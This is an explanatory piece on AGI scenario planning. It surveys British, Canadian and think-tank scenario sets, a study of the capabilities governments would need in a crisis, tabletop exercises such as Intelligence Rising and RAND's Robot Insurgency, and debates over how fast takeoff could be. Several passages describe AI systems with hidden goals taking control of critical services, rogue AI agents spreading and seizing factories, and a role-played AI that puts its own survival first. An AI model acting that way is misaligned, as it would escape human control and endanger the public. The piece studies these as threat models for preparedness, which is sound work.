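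Twenty experts from universities, governments and non-profit groups commented on drafts. The team left out anyone who worked directly for the AI industry. Arms Race originally ended in open conflict, but some reviewers thought the two powers might act more cautiously, so the team added the standoff as a second ending.

The published map places the five scenarios on two axes: whether automated research makes progress fast or gradual, and whether one developer dominates or many compete. In its guide to the scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations admits that these axes are "not precisely defined" and that the positions are approximate. The map is a reading aid, and the scenarios are distinguished mainly by their answers to the nine questions.

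The team ruled out an arms race in scenarios where AI doesn't greatly speed up AI research, because it thought governments wouldn't treat AI as urgent enough. But governments can race towards something that doesn't exist yet. The United States started building an atomic bomb partly out of fear of a German one that was never close to completion.

The Centre for Future Generations also left out worlds with very powerful open models and no large-scale misuse. It says it didn't consider these worlds unlikely. It thought misuse mattered more to policymakers and wanted to keep the set of scenarios small. That is a reasonable choice, but someone who reads only the finished scenarios could conclude that releasing a powerful model always ends badly.

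### Sets made for governments

Britain and Canada have used similar methods to prepare their officials, but they chose their final worlds differently.

| Exercise | Uncertainties | Combinations | How the organisers reached the final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | Nine, with two values each | 512 | Staff discarded and grouped combinations, then revised the stories with experts |
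| British government, first edition | Five, with two extremes each | 32 | Consistency checks left 13, and experts voted for five |
| Canadian workshop | Three, with five, two and three values | 30 | The authors picked five that raised neglected security risks |

The British work comes from the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers. More than 70 experts contributed to the first edition in 2023, and they voted for the five worlds they found most diverse and informative. The names in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) include "AI 'Wild West'" and "AI Disappoints". Officials rewrote all five for the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which covers three speeds of progress:

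- Progress slows, and by 2030 AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In "Slow Burn" it causes less disruption than expected. In "Open Frontier" open models nearly catch up with closed ones, which spreads both the profits and the opportunities for crime.
- Progress continues, and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In "Augmented Growth" people stay involved in most work and the economy booms. In "Transformation Economy" AI replaces large numbers of office workers, and most of the profits go abroad.
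- Progress accelerates, and AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In "Take-Off" the United States and China neglect safety as they race, and AI systems with hidden goals gain control of critical services.

The officials score each world from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties: capability, access, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, which still means AI considerably better than that of 2026. But Open Frontier scores 5 for access and Slow Burn only 3, so comparing them shows how much futures can differ even if AI turns out equally capable.

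The scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that a department can add its own policy to each world and see what changes. If a scenario already included a successful British policy, nobody could tell how that world would look without it.

The Canadian scenarios began with a one-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025, held by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. About 30 people attended, including intelligence officials, researchers and people from AI companies. Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined five speeds of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possibilities for the number of leading developers.

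One set of five scenarios includes a world where AI stalls and another where it stops just short of AGI. In the other three, superintelligence exists by 2030. Several developers each control one in the first of these, a single developer controls the only one in the second, and nobody can control it in the third. The set leans toward extreme worlds because governments had mostly neglected them.

They then sorted policies into two kinds. "No regrets" policies, such as monitoring AI incidents and protecting whistleblowers, help in most or all of the worlds, while "necessary bets" matter mainly in one. Planners would normally keep the bets in reserve, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota think governments may need to start on both kinds at once because AI could advance suddenly. That would be difficult because some of the bets conflict. The bet for a stall is to encourage rapid adoption of AI, and one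 of the bets for the near-AGI world is an international limit on adoption.

RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, concentrates on international power. A RAND newsletter about the report, *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), describes AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can. The report's eight scenarios, which have names such as "Cold War 2" and "The Corked Bottle", start from the arrival of AGI and explore how it could affect the world order. The British scenarios give much more space to jobs and public services.

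Some of the scenario sets resemble one another partly because the same people worked on them. Cass-Beggs and da Mota advised the Centre for Future Generations, as did Kokotajlo and Lifland of *AI 2027* and a member of Convergence Analysis. Agreement between these groups is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between groups with no people in common.

### Unequal chances and missing worlds

When a report gives five futures a chapter each, readers can easily treat them as equally likely. If one future has a 70 percent chance of coming true and the other four share the remaining 30 percent, a policy that works only in those four has just a 30 percent chance of working, even though it works in most of the futures in the report.

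The British scenarios have no probabilities attached, and the Government Office for Science treated estimating them as outside the project's scope. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning probabilities but decided against it because it wanted readers to take each future seriously on its own terms. Leaving them out stops officials from reading only the most likely scenario, but it doesn't remove judgements about likelihood. One of the think tank's main conclusions is that futures without major disruption are unlikely.

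Cass-Beggs and da Mota are more open about their doubts. They call the stall scenario "highly unrealistic" given recent trends, and say nearly the same about anyone controlling a superintelligence by 2030. They included controllable superintelligence because some companies and politicians are counting on it. Their summary chart lists all five worlds on equal terms, even though they consider three of them improbable.

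Convergence Analysis suggests a sensible compromise: using scenarios to find out what needs forecasting. If a policy works whenever progress is slow and fails whenever it is fast, planners need to estimate the odds of fast progress but don't need to forecast most other things. This takes much less forecasting than assigning a probability to every scenario.

Readers of a set of scenarios are less likely to notice a missing future than an unlikely one. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its five scenarios generally assume more capable AI will lead to more use of AI. Laws, high costs or public distrust could keep very capable systems out of most workplaces, but none of the scenarios is about such a future. Officials who rely on the set might prepare for mass unemployment and overlook the possibility of a long dispute about who may use AI.

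The Canadian team left out worlds where AGI exists without superintelligence because it expects superintelligence to follow AGI almost immediately. Plan A depends on people holding AI at roughly that stage for years. An official using only the Canadian scenarios could not test the plan's central idea, even though such a world was one of the 30 original combinations.

### Which capabilities would a government need?

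Testing a policy in several imagined futures shows officials where it might fail, but they still have to decide which teams, powers and equipment to prepare. In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues tried to work this out by collecting a library of AI crises and asking what a government would need to be able to do in each.

The team covered four dangers: AI escaping human control, somebody using AI to concentrate power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. They chose three yes-or-no questions for each danger, which gives eight combinations of answers. For cyberattacks, the questions were whether anyone intends the harm, whether only a few people have access to the AI, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The team looked for a published scenario to fit each combination and preferred the most severe if several fit.

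Stating the questions in advance makes it easier to see what the library leaves out. The United States once based a national list of emergency capabilities on 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, so the list was weighted towards terrorism.

The team defined a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in public use. It listed 65 of these and designed five questions to ask about each one in every scenario:

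1. Does the crisis create a need for it?
2. Could a competent government improvise it in time?
3. Would the response fail without it?
4. How much would it help, on a three-point scale?
5. How much harm would it do to other people, on a three-point scale?

A capability is indispensable in a scenario if the crisis creates a need for it, it would at least partly work, and nothing could replace it. The full table covers 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios, or 1,820 cells with up to five answers each. The team had time to rate only 13 capabilities, none more than twice, and Mengesha and colleagues present the results as an illustration of the method.

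In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so a government that lacked any one of those 12 might fail altogether. Far fewer were indispensable for biological attacks. One scenario about power, "Winning the AGI Race", had no indispensable capabilities, which could mean that the list has a gap or that an emergency response is the wrong remedy.

The measured gap between what each kind of crisis demanded and what a government could improvise was 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for concentrated power. It was smaller for biological attacks (38 percent) and cyberattacks (36 percent), where existing institutions can handle part of the response.

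The researchers then ranked the capabilities by five different rules, to suit governments with different attitudes to risk. One rule counts any capability that helps without causing severe harm, while another counts only those that would be irreplaceable in the worst cases. Getting institutions to act and coordinating with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if this result holds up, a government could start preparing before it has agreed on a strategy. They recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking its contacts with AI companies and allies, which would cost little.

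Four of the five rules accept a capability that is only partly effective, and this similarity makes their agreement less impressive. The fifth requires a decisive effect and produced a very different ranking. Under that rule, getting institutions to act qualified in only about one of 28 scenarios (4 percent), while containing AI systems already in use qualified in about nine (32 percent). A government that wants to be able to stop a crisis would therefore need to prepare different capabilities from one that only wants to help manage it.

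The ratings are also the team's own guesses, often about things no government has done. The researchers gave every scenario the same weight to avoid predicting which would happen, but they admit that this makes the choice of scenarios a kind of prediction. When they compared their library with the British government's five worlds, they found that each crisis could happen in at least two of the worlds. But most fit a world closer to Take-Off, and the majority could not happen in Slow Burn, so a government that expects AI progress to slow would have reason to prepare for far fewer crises.

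## Playing a scenario out with people in roles

Mengesha and colleagues had to guess how governments would cope with crises that none has faced. In a tabletop exercise, people play roles and respond as a facilitator reveals what happens next, and their responses replace some of that guesswork.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) places tabletop exercises between decision games and full-scale wargames. A decision game takes an hour or two, and participants only answer questions about a written situation. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year to prepare. The tabletop exercises about AGI described here take two to five hours.

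### The case for role-play

An author who writes both sides of a conflict knows what each side is hiding. In *AI 2027*, the same team decided that China would steal an American AI system, how well the company would guard it and when anyone would notice. In a role-playing exercise, one player wants to steal the system, another wants to keep it, and neither knows the other's plans. Because they look for each other's weak points, they may find moves that a lone author would miss or would leave out for spoiling the plot. Players can also refuse to sign a treaty they think is a bad deal, even where an author would have made the characters agree because the story needed it.

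Role-play also gives decision-makers practice. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) expect the American government to make much of its AGI policy in response to particular crises, because AGI's effects could be very large but nobody can specify them in advance. Officials can still rehearse a crisis and notice what they lack. Rich Girven, who writes about these exercises for RAND, says their goal is to prepare people rather than to predict events.

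Practice doesn't require opponents, but finding unexpected moves usually does. *Intelligence Rising*, the longest-running game about AGI, has opponents.

### How Intelligence Rising works

Shahar Avin of CSER and two researchers at Oxford tried out an early version of the game *Intelligence Rising* in 2017. The game had almost no rules until a design workshop in 2019. According to CSER, the designers wanted decision-makers to test their assumptions about AI, and the game now exists in five versions, including a board game.

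Teams compete to build "radically transformative AI", which means AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In the game, this can be an AGI that pursues goals or a collection of specialised AI services that together are just as powerful. A game usually has 8 to 12 players and works like this:

1. Players form four teams. Two are governments, the United States and China, and two are companies, such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent or Baidu.
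2. Each turn covers two years. The teams negotiate, then each chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything from a visa scheme to a naval blockade. Each also divides its research effort among AI projects.
3. Every team commits itself before it learns what the others have chosen. A team can keep its actions or its research secret.
4. The facilitator works out the results of all the moves together, and handles secret ones in private. Each team has scores for soft power (influence), hard power (military strength), cyber power and budget. The facilitator uses these scores, dice and a good deal of judgement to decide what succeeds.
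5. Research moves a team up a "technology tree" with four levels. One branch covers language and understanding of the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex surroundings. New technologies bring "concerns", such as disinformation, which make the world less stable if nobody deals with them.
6. A team that reaches the top can deploy radically transformative AI. The facilitator then rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but there are also outcomes in which everybody loses.

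Suppose Microsoft's players sign a treaty pausing advanced research until safety work catches up, then secretly continue it. China's players use one of their two actions to hack Microsoft. The facilitator compares the teams' cyber power, rolls the dice and privately tells China's players what they found, while the American government's players still believe Microsoft is complying with the treaty. China's players can then expose Microsoft, copy its work, or keep quiet and use the knowledge later.

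### What happened in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Most of their evidence comes from the memories of three facilitators who had also helped design the game. Facilitators were supposed to fill in a form about the main events after each game, but they did so for only 17 of the 43.

A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who hadn't run any of the games, gave the facilitators their own forms to reread. Each of them then made a list of what policymakers should know about AI, what kept happening in the games, and how running them had changed the facilitator's own mind. Saeri led a session in which they sorted these answers into groups. They found twelve recurring patterns in the play:

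1. Governments and companies spied on one another, mostly by hacking.
2. Several teams often reached radically transformative AI in the same final turn.
3. Companies raced one another. They told governments how important safety was and then often neglected it themselves.
4. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it deploying its AI.
5. Players split into an American bloc and a Chinese one.
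6. Conflict over Taiwan was common but rarely decided the game.
7. Cooperation was difficult and usually depended on governments imposing it. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or to develop AI jointly, somebody often cheated.
8. Governments reacted slowly, and the world became less stable. In one example, stability fell from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.
9. American elections interrupted long-term plans, especially when a Republican president replaced a Democrat.
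10. American companies argued with their government about autonomous weapons but often agreed to build them in return for resources or favourable policies.
11. Every team tried to collect researchers, computing power and data.
12. Interruptions to the supply of chips slowed AI down without stopping it, and increased mistrust.

Some of these patterns come largely from the rules. The designers built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, and they made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, so it is unsurprising that governments fell behind. Elections recur because the rules require one every second turn. The facilitators also report that nationalising an AI company was easier in China than in the United States, but they had made American players get past extra checks, such as opposition in Congress.

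The players contributed more to other patterns. The organisers introduced China's government and its technology company as separate teams, but the two teams spent most turns planning together at the same table, without anyone telling them to.

The most worrying result is that no team with radically transformative AI delayed deploying it because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered the chance to wait in almost every game. Many players knew about the dangers and had talked about them during the game. In some games, players paused earlier, before anyone had built AGI, and those games often went better.

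The rules may also explain part of this, because a team that waits to deploy its AI in the final turn loses its chance to win, while a real company could still deploy the next year.

The players weren't typical of the public or of governments. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked, or were training to work, in AI development or governance. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members are concerned about AI. Of the games with a physical location, 21 were in Britain, seven were in the United States and none was in China.

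Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They add that the facilitators' conclusions aren't independent, because the facilitators are similar in age, gender and academic background and regularly shared lessons with each other. The game also gives start-ups too small a part, even though they had produced some of the leading AI systems. The team would like people in other parts of the world to design their own games and compare results.

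### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

In most RAND exercises, all participants play on the same side. Ten to sixteen participants usually play members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the American president in a crisis. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and leads the meeting. Each participant represents the interests of their office but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

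Each crisis is both an emergency and a "signpost" on the way to a world transformed by AI. Participants have to deal with the immediate damage while working out whether their usual assumptions still hold. The story is set only 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world much like today's apart from the crisis.

The exercise has two turns:

- In the first, an expert briefs the participants on intelligence reports and public information. They ask questions, discuss options that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend what the president should do.
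- In the second, the crisis grows worse or takes an unexpected direction, and they go through the process again. The facilitator then asks them to reconsider their earlier advice.

Some groups also work backwards to ask what could have prevented the crisis. RAND's analysts take notes and look for the questions that decisions depended on, the capabilities participants wished they had, and the "playbooks", or ready-made plans, they wished somebody had written.

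A session takes two hours and requires no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many groups. Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of participants' time, which works out to about 13 people per run. RAND's later *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports hundreds of runs.

RAND writes the scenarios beforehand. Because nobody plays China, an exercise like this can't show how a rival would respond to an American threat. It is better suited to practice and to finding gaps in a government's preparations.

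### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran the *Robot Insurgency* scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and Smith and colleagues published the results on 22 October. The 50 participants were 17 current or former officials, seven of them very senior, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the twelve people in the third run were analysts, but all eleven in the fourth were current or former officials.

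The scenario opens with a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the United States. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

The participants' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected:

| Suspect | What participants wanted to do | China's position |
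|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful partner |
| A rogue AI system | Lock down networks quickly, before it spreads | Vital partner |

A president can't do all of this at once. Sending forces to the Taiwan Strait would make it very hard to get China's help against a rogue AI system. Participants also leaned towards more aggressive responses because they worried that more attacks might be coming.

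They therefore suggested measures that would make sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres the attacker might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

A week later in the story, the government learns that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

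All four groups now wanted to strike back but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. All four also thought they would need help from other countries, including China, and wanted a private channel to Beijing that existed before the crisis. One group pointed out that the AI agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks that the government would need for any of this.

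Participants were stuck on several practical questions:

- They didn't know which machines were most vulnerable or whether the government could switch them off. Private companies own many of them, and some come from abroad. Built-in off switches might help, but two groups were concerned about security and civil rights.
- They wanted a list of the infrastructure that they should disconnect first, but had only the government's general list of critical sectors.
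- They couldn't estimate how much social and economic harm their own emergency measures would do.
- Two groups disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some participants wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines. Others feared that people would wreck equipment that the country needed to recover.
- They had no way to judge the AI agents' motives, and most of the people who might be able to analyse them worked for private companies.

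Three priorities came out of the exercise: a team that can quickly analyse AI systems and cyberattacks, sturdier infrastructure with backups, and a detailed response plan. Many participants thought that once a rogue AI system had spread as far as it did in the second turn, an effective response might be nearly impossible.

Participants naturally wanted to know who was responsible, because the organisers had withheld that information. What they learned about China is more useful because, if the likely explanations call for opposite policies towards the same country, a government has a specific reason to improve its ability to trace AI attacks. The list of capabilities is weaker evidence because participants could wish for anything without having to pay for it.

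Smith and colleagues plan to run the scenario again with some of these capabilities, such as rapid tracing, already in place to see which ones help. That would be a much better test, as long as they keep everything else the same, unlike in the first four runs, when they made small changes to the scenario.

### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project, which used exercises to find mistakes in *AI 2027*, also runs them for AI researchers, congressional staff and journalists. The original version takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. It begins in April 2027, when, in the story, an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The team starts there because it has little confidence in its forecast beyond that point, when it expects governments to consider extreme measures.

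The *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, offered by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, begins in January 2028 with an AI system that works like a remote employee. The roles include the American government, China, the leaders of an AI company, its safety team, the press and public, and the AI systems themselves. Each turn takes about 30 minutes and covers one to three months. The facilitator, known as "Reality", plays the rest of the world, settles disputed actions and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain.

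When someone plays the AI systems, the systems can respond to what people do, unlike the silent agents in *Robot Insurgency*. Steven Adler describes playing this role in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. He rolled dice to determine his character's values. The character wasn't evil, but if forced to choose, it would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity. Adler noted that he isn't a superintelligence, so his plans were probably all worse than a real one's would be.

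Most runs end with superintelligence, which does what people intended in some runs but not in others. Sometimes governments do so little that the leading company takes power. Every run has included cyberattacks, some have included an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have ended in a world war.

These games are not evidence that superintelligence is likely. In Adler's session, AI advanced at the speed forecast in *AI 2027*, and the players could not change that. The range of outcomes is more informative, since one starting point led to many more than the two endings in the published story.

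The team also wants an online version that millions of people could play. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* describes a plan in which language models could play the other characters, so nobody would have to facilitate. This would make the exercise much cheaper, but its realism would depend on how accurately a language model portrays China or an American president.

### Writing scenarios as a group

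Members of the same team have also organised sessions in which participants write scenarios instead of playing roles. Eli Lifland helped to run one and reported on it in *Scenario Forecasting Workshop*. Each person wrote a forecast in five stages, from the present to superintelligence. They then read one another's forecasts in groups of three and answered questions such as when they would expect superintelligence if events followed a group member's scenario as far as the third stage. They answered similar questions about the chances that humanity would lose power and that the future would be good. Two people who disagree about the ending can use the answers to find the stage where their disagreement begins.

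A simpler version takes 75 minutes. Participants have to write their best guess about the future in a template called *Your name's AGI scenario*. They spend 35 minutes writing about the arrival of AGI, including who builds it, who finds out and whether anyone steals it, and 40 minutes on what follows, up to the fate of humanity. The template defines AGI as AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task and is also faster and cheaper. Superintelligence might be as far above the best humans as they are above an average professional.

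Nearly all of the 23 people who gave feedback on the original workshop thought it was a good use of their time, and they generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. Lifland thought the workshop mostly got people to do something they had already been meaning to do. Unlike a role-play, which ends with one shared history, the workshop leaves each person with their own history, but nobody faces an opponent who wants the story to go differently.

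### Games as evidence

Forty-three games can provide fairly strong evidence about the people who play them. Suppose 40 teams had the chance to delay deploying radically transformative AI and none did. If 8 percent of such teams were willing to wait, the chance that at least one of the 40 would have waited is about 96 percent (1 − 0.92^40). The calculation assumes the games were independent, which they weren't, and it applies only to teams like these. The directors of a real company would have lawyers, shareholders and regulators to think about, and would face the consequences of their decision.

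People may also be poor at playing their roles. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that their mostly American and European players were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones, and that confident players weren't necessarily accurate. Even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one. This weakens the evidence for the pattern about elections, which depends on players making that switch. The facilitators reply that the wide variation in how players portrayed Republican presidents reflects real uncertainty about what such a president would do.

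The facilitators also found that the players representing China usually took AI safety at least as seriously as those representing the American government, and behaved more predictably. They became more willing to accept China "winning" the race if an agreement protected Western countries' independence. But this is mainly evidence of how Western players imagine China, and basing policy on it would be risky.

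Facilitators have more influence when players can try anything, because somebody has to decide on the spot whether each action works. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that they differed over how to handle nationalisation and how safe an advanced AI system turned out to be, which could decide the game. Large wargames often give such decisions to a separate group, called a white cell, but that takes more people. RAND avoids much of the problem by writing the crisis in advance, but as a result its participants don't find out what their choices would have led to.

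The designers' best defence is that they mainly want to teach and prepare people. A game can do this even if its events are unlikely, just as a pilot can learn from a simulated engine failure without expecting a real one. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues also use their games to support policy advice. They suggest that governments consider strict regulation before there is scientific consensus or firm evidence of harm, and that they explore early whether to nationalise AI companies. That may be good advice, but it needs support from outside the games. The facilitators say that running the games made them much more worried about a war over AI, but they themselves decided whether the attacks in those games succeeded.

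How often something happens in a game is therefore a poor guide to how likely it is in the world, but a surprising move can be useful even if it happens only once. If a losing team blockades Taiwan and the other teams don't know how to respond, officials can check whether their own government has a plan.

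## What makes a future with AGI plausible

A surprising move in a game or event in a written scenario is worth planning for only if it could really happen. Nearly everyone who writes about a future with AGI calls that future plausible, but they disagree about what makes one plausible. The clearest example is from January 2022, when the Future of Life Institute announced its worldbuilding contest and readers argued that nobody could write a plausible world under its rules.

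### Three tests

In their podcast interview for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre and Yelizarova asked for worlds that were internally consistent, obeyed the laws of physics and used technology that could plausibly exist by 2045. Critics cared at least as much about whether governments and companies would behave as they do in real life, which a world can get wrong even if it meets those three requirements.

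Science and engineering limit how fast things can happen as well as what can happen. In *AI 2040*, for example, world output grows by about 70 percent a year during the 2030s, doubling every 16 months. Unless factories, mines and power stations became much more productive, the economy would have to duplicate them all just as often. Replication this fast is physically possible, since bacteria can copy themselves in under an hour, but a modern chip factory takes years to build.

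A hardware engineer who commented on the AI Futures Project's blog thinks that people with a software background keep overlooking physical limits. He wrote that robots improve one physical prototype at a time and that nobody can double TSMC's capacity within a year. This is a good objection to a scenario set next year. It is weaker against a scenario in which AI designs the factories and robots build them, because the engineer's experience comes from a world where people design and build factories.

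A reader can test whether governments and companies in a scenario behave plausibly by asking, at each date, what each one knows, what it wants and whether it has a better option. If one company has had the only AGI for five years and its competitors are still in business, the author has to explain why. The company might fear its regulators, or its owners might be unusually restrained.

Internal consistency is easier to check because the reader needs only the scenario. If medicine has extended life to 120 and a character retires at 65 on a state pension, someone has to pay for 55 years of retirement. This test is also the easiest to pass. A treaty under which every country willingly gives up its chips seems implausible, but it breaks no law of physics and may fit the rest of the story.

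### Could AGI exist for five years without upsetting the world?

The rules of the Future of Life Institute's contest called for stories in which AGI has existed for five years and the world is at peace, with a steady balance of power. The first reader to comment on the announcement expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, and at about the same time a "technological singularity", a burst of progress too fast for anyone to foresee the results. On that view, no story could both follow the rules and be plausible, and publishing stories that followed them would teach people false assumptions.

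A reader named Czynski went further and said the rules depicted "no takeoff at all". Czynski argued that an AI that improved itself even slightly would disrupt relations between countries and transform many industries at once, whereas under the rules it transformed them one after another.

The most careful reply almost certainly came from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, since another participant credits the argument to "Rohin". He pointed out that the objection assumes a very fast takeoff. He then took Paul Christiano's definition of a slow one, in a version where world output doubles over eight years before it first doubles within two, and worked out how much time it leaves:

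1. Output that doubles in eight years grows by about 9 percent a year, because 1.09 multiplied by itself eight times is about 2.
2. Suppose growth reaches 9 percent halfway through those eight years, and call the AI of that moment AGI. Four years of the doubling remain.
3. The first two-year doubling starts after that, so it ends at least 4 + 2 = 6 years after AGI.
4. The first doubling within half a year, and the singularity, come later still.

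More than six years therefore separate AGI from the sharpest acceleration, and the rules asked for only five.

The sums are right, but they assume a weaker kind of AGI than the organisers intended. Shah said the term was ambiguous enough for entrants to choose a definition, but Yelizarova had defined it as AI at least as good as a human at every task. China grew at about 9 percent a year for three decades with ordinary technology, and an economy with machines like that would probably grow much faster unless they were very scarce or expensive.

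The growth rate is also little guide to the balance of power. Czynski answered that even this much growth would cause moderate to major disruption between countries, but that depends on which countries grow. If all three powers grow by 9 percent a year, their relative sizes stay the same. If one grows by 9 percent a year and the others by 3 percent, it gains about 57 percent on them in eight years, which is hard to call a steady balance.

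A slow takeoff is also closer to a fast one than the two names suggest. A comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows this with a simple model in which AI can replace human workers perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Let human output stay at 1 and let AI output triple every year:

| Year | AI output | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
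| 5 | 3 | 4 |

Total output roughly doubles in the first four years and doubles again in the fifth, so this takeoff barely counts as slow by Christiano's original definition. If AI output grew any faster, the one-year doubling would come before the four-year doubling, and the takeoff would be fast. The commenter, apparently Christiano himself, had once given fast takeoff a 30 percent chance but later raised that to 40 or 50 percent.

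One of the contest's organisers defended the rules differently. He said superintelligence need not bring a singularity, and that forecasters on Metaculus gave about a 20 percent chance to a takeoff lasting more than 60 months. A reader dismissed this number, arguing that people who expect a singularity have no reason to tie up points until after it. The organiser replied that Metaculus forecasters don't stake points, and the reader accepted the correction.

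A 20 percent chance is high enough to make a future plausible, but that figure covers only the length of takeoff. Entrants also had to imagine a world that stayed peaceful and kept its balance of power. When someone called a world without power upsets "a bit implausible", participants briefly discussed whether that meant less than 5 percent, but they didn't settle on a number. If they had, some of the disagreement might have disappeared.

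Kokotajlo proposed a scenario that formally satisfied every contest rule. In it, AGI already has mature technology and all the real power, but people have asked it to release inventions slowly and leave many decisions to the old governments. A defender of the contest, who had no connection with the organisers, said this was exactly the sort of work the organisers wanted.

Later in the Future of Life Institute discussion, Czynski replied that developers who asked so little of their AGI couldn't stop a second or third developer from asking for much more. In Czynski's view, anyone who described such a world had "written the bottom line first". Another reader thought a true AGI could quietly prevent rivals from appearing. If so, the peaceful world of 2045 is possible, but its three powers are balanced mostly in appearance.

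One prospective entrant assumed that AI with goals of its own would emerge suddenly and be very hard to control, yet found the rules' five-year requirement easy to meet. Yass's winning world starts from a similar assumption.

### Rapid self-improvement and normal technology

People in the 2022 dispute judged the same rules so differently because they started with different ideas of how AI develops. Two of these ideas differ so much that people who hold one find scenarios based on the other absurd.

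Some people expect a small advance to produce an overwhelming result. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that a future kind of AI, unlike today's language models, could go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent with 0 to 30 person-years of research, which is at most three years of work for ten people. *AI 2027*, which many readers considered wildly fast, allows millions of person-years for the same step. If the lower estimate is right, one group could pull far ahead even without AI improving itself. Nobody would use the system before it was able to take over, so the public and most governments would get no warning. The essay acknowledges that this view is unusual and that language models have developed very differently.

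Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take nearly the opposite position in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. A new method first has to become a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because they had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially in work where mistakes are dangerous, and they think people can remain in control throughout.

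Each view gives a different verdict on the same event:

| Event in a scenario | If a small advance leads to superintelligence | If AI spreads like electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Several companies stay about level for five years after AGI | Hardly possible unless someone holds AI back | Quite likely |
| Most office jobs disappear within three years | Possible, but minor compared with everything else | Very unlikely |
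| An AI accident warns governments in time | Unlikely, because the first serious accident could be the last | Likely, with many small accidents first |

Sarma and colleagues divide such disagreements into those about what current methods can achieve, how fast AI's abilities will grow, and how fast society will change as a result. Someone who expects very fast progress in laboratories but very slow change in hospitals and courts would find the contest's familiar-looking 2045 more believable than either side does.

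Evidence about today's adoption of AI can't fully decide between the two views. Narayanan and Kapoor predict a slow spread through ordinary businesses, but people who expect a sudden breakthrough in one laboratory would also expect slow adoption until shortly before it. Authors can at least say which view their story assumes. Readers who reject that view will then know they disagree with the premise and won't need to look for mistakes in the plot.

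### Easy mode

Kokotajlo's second objection to the contest applies to any hopeful scenario. He didn't mind the contest asking for a good future, but whether the future goes well depends partly on facts that writers can't change, such as how hard it is to make AI safe and whether clear warning signs appear before it becomes dangerous. Writers who need a happy ending will tend to assume convenient answers to these questions instead of probable ones, which he called playing on "easy mode".

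A commenter on the Future of Life Institute's announcement of its worldbuilding contest asked readers to imagine a similar contest about COVID-19 in January 2020, with prizes for stories in which few people die and the economy hardly suffers. He expected entrants to write about a virus that was less infectious and less deadly than the real one, with better masks and more obedient citizens. A government that based its policies on these stories might order lockdowns harsh enough to do great economic damage but too mild to stop the virus.

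A plan based on one wrong fact can be worthless even when the rest of it is sensible. Suppose planners believe that each infected person would normally infect two others. A lockdown that prevents 55 percent of infections would cut this to 0.9, and the outbreak would shrink. If the true figure is three, the same lockdown cuts it only to 1.35, and the outbreak keeps growing even though people have endured the same restrictions.

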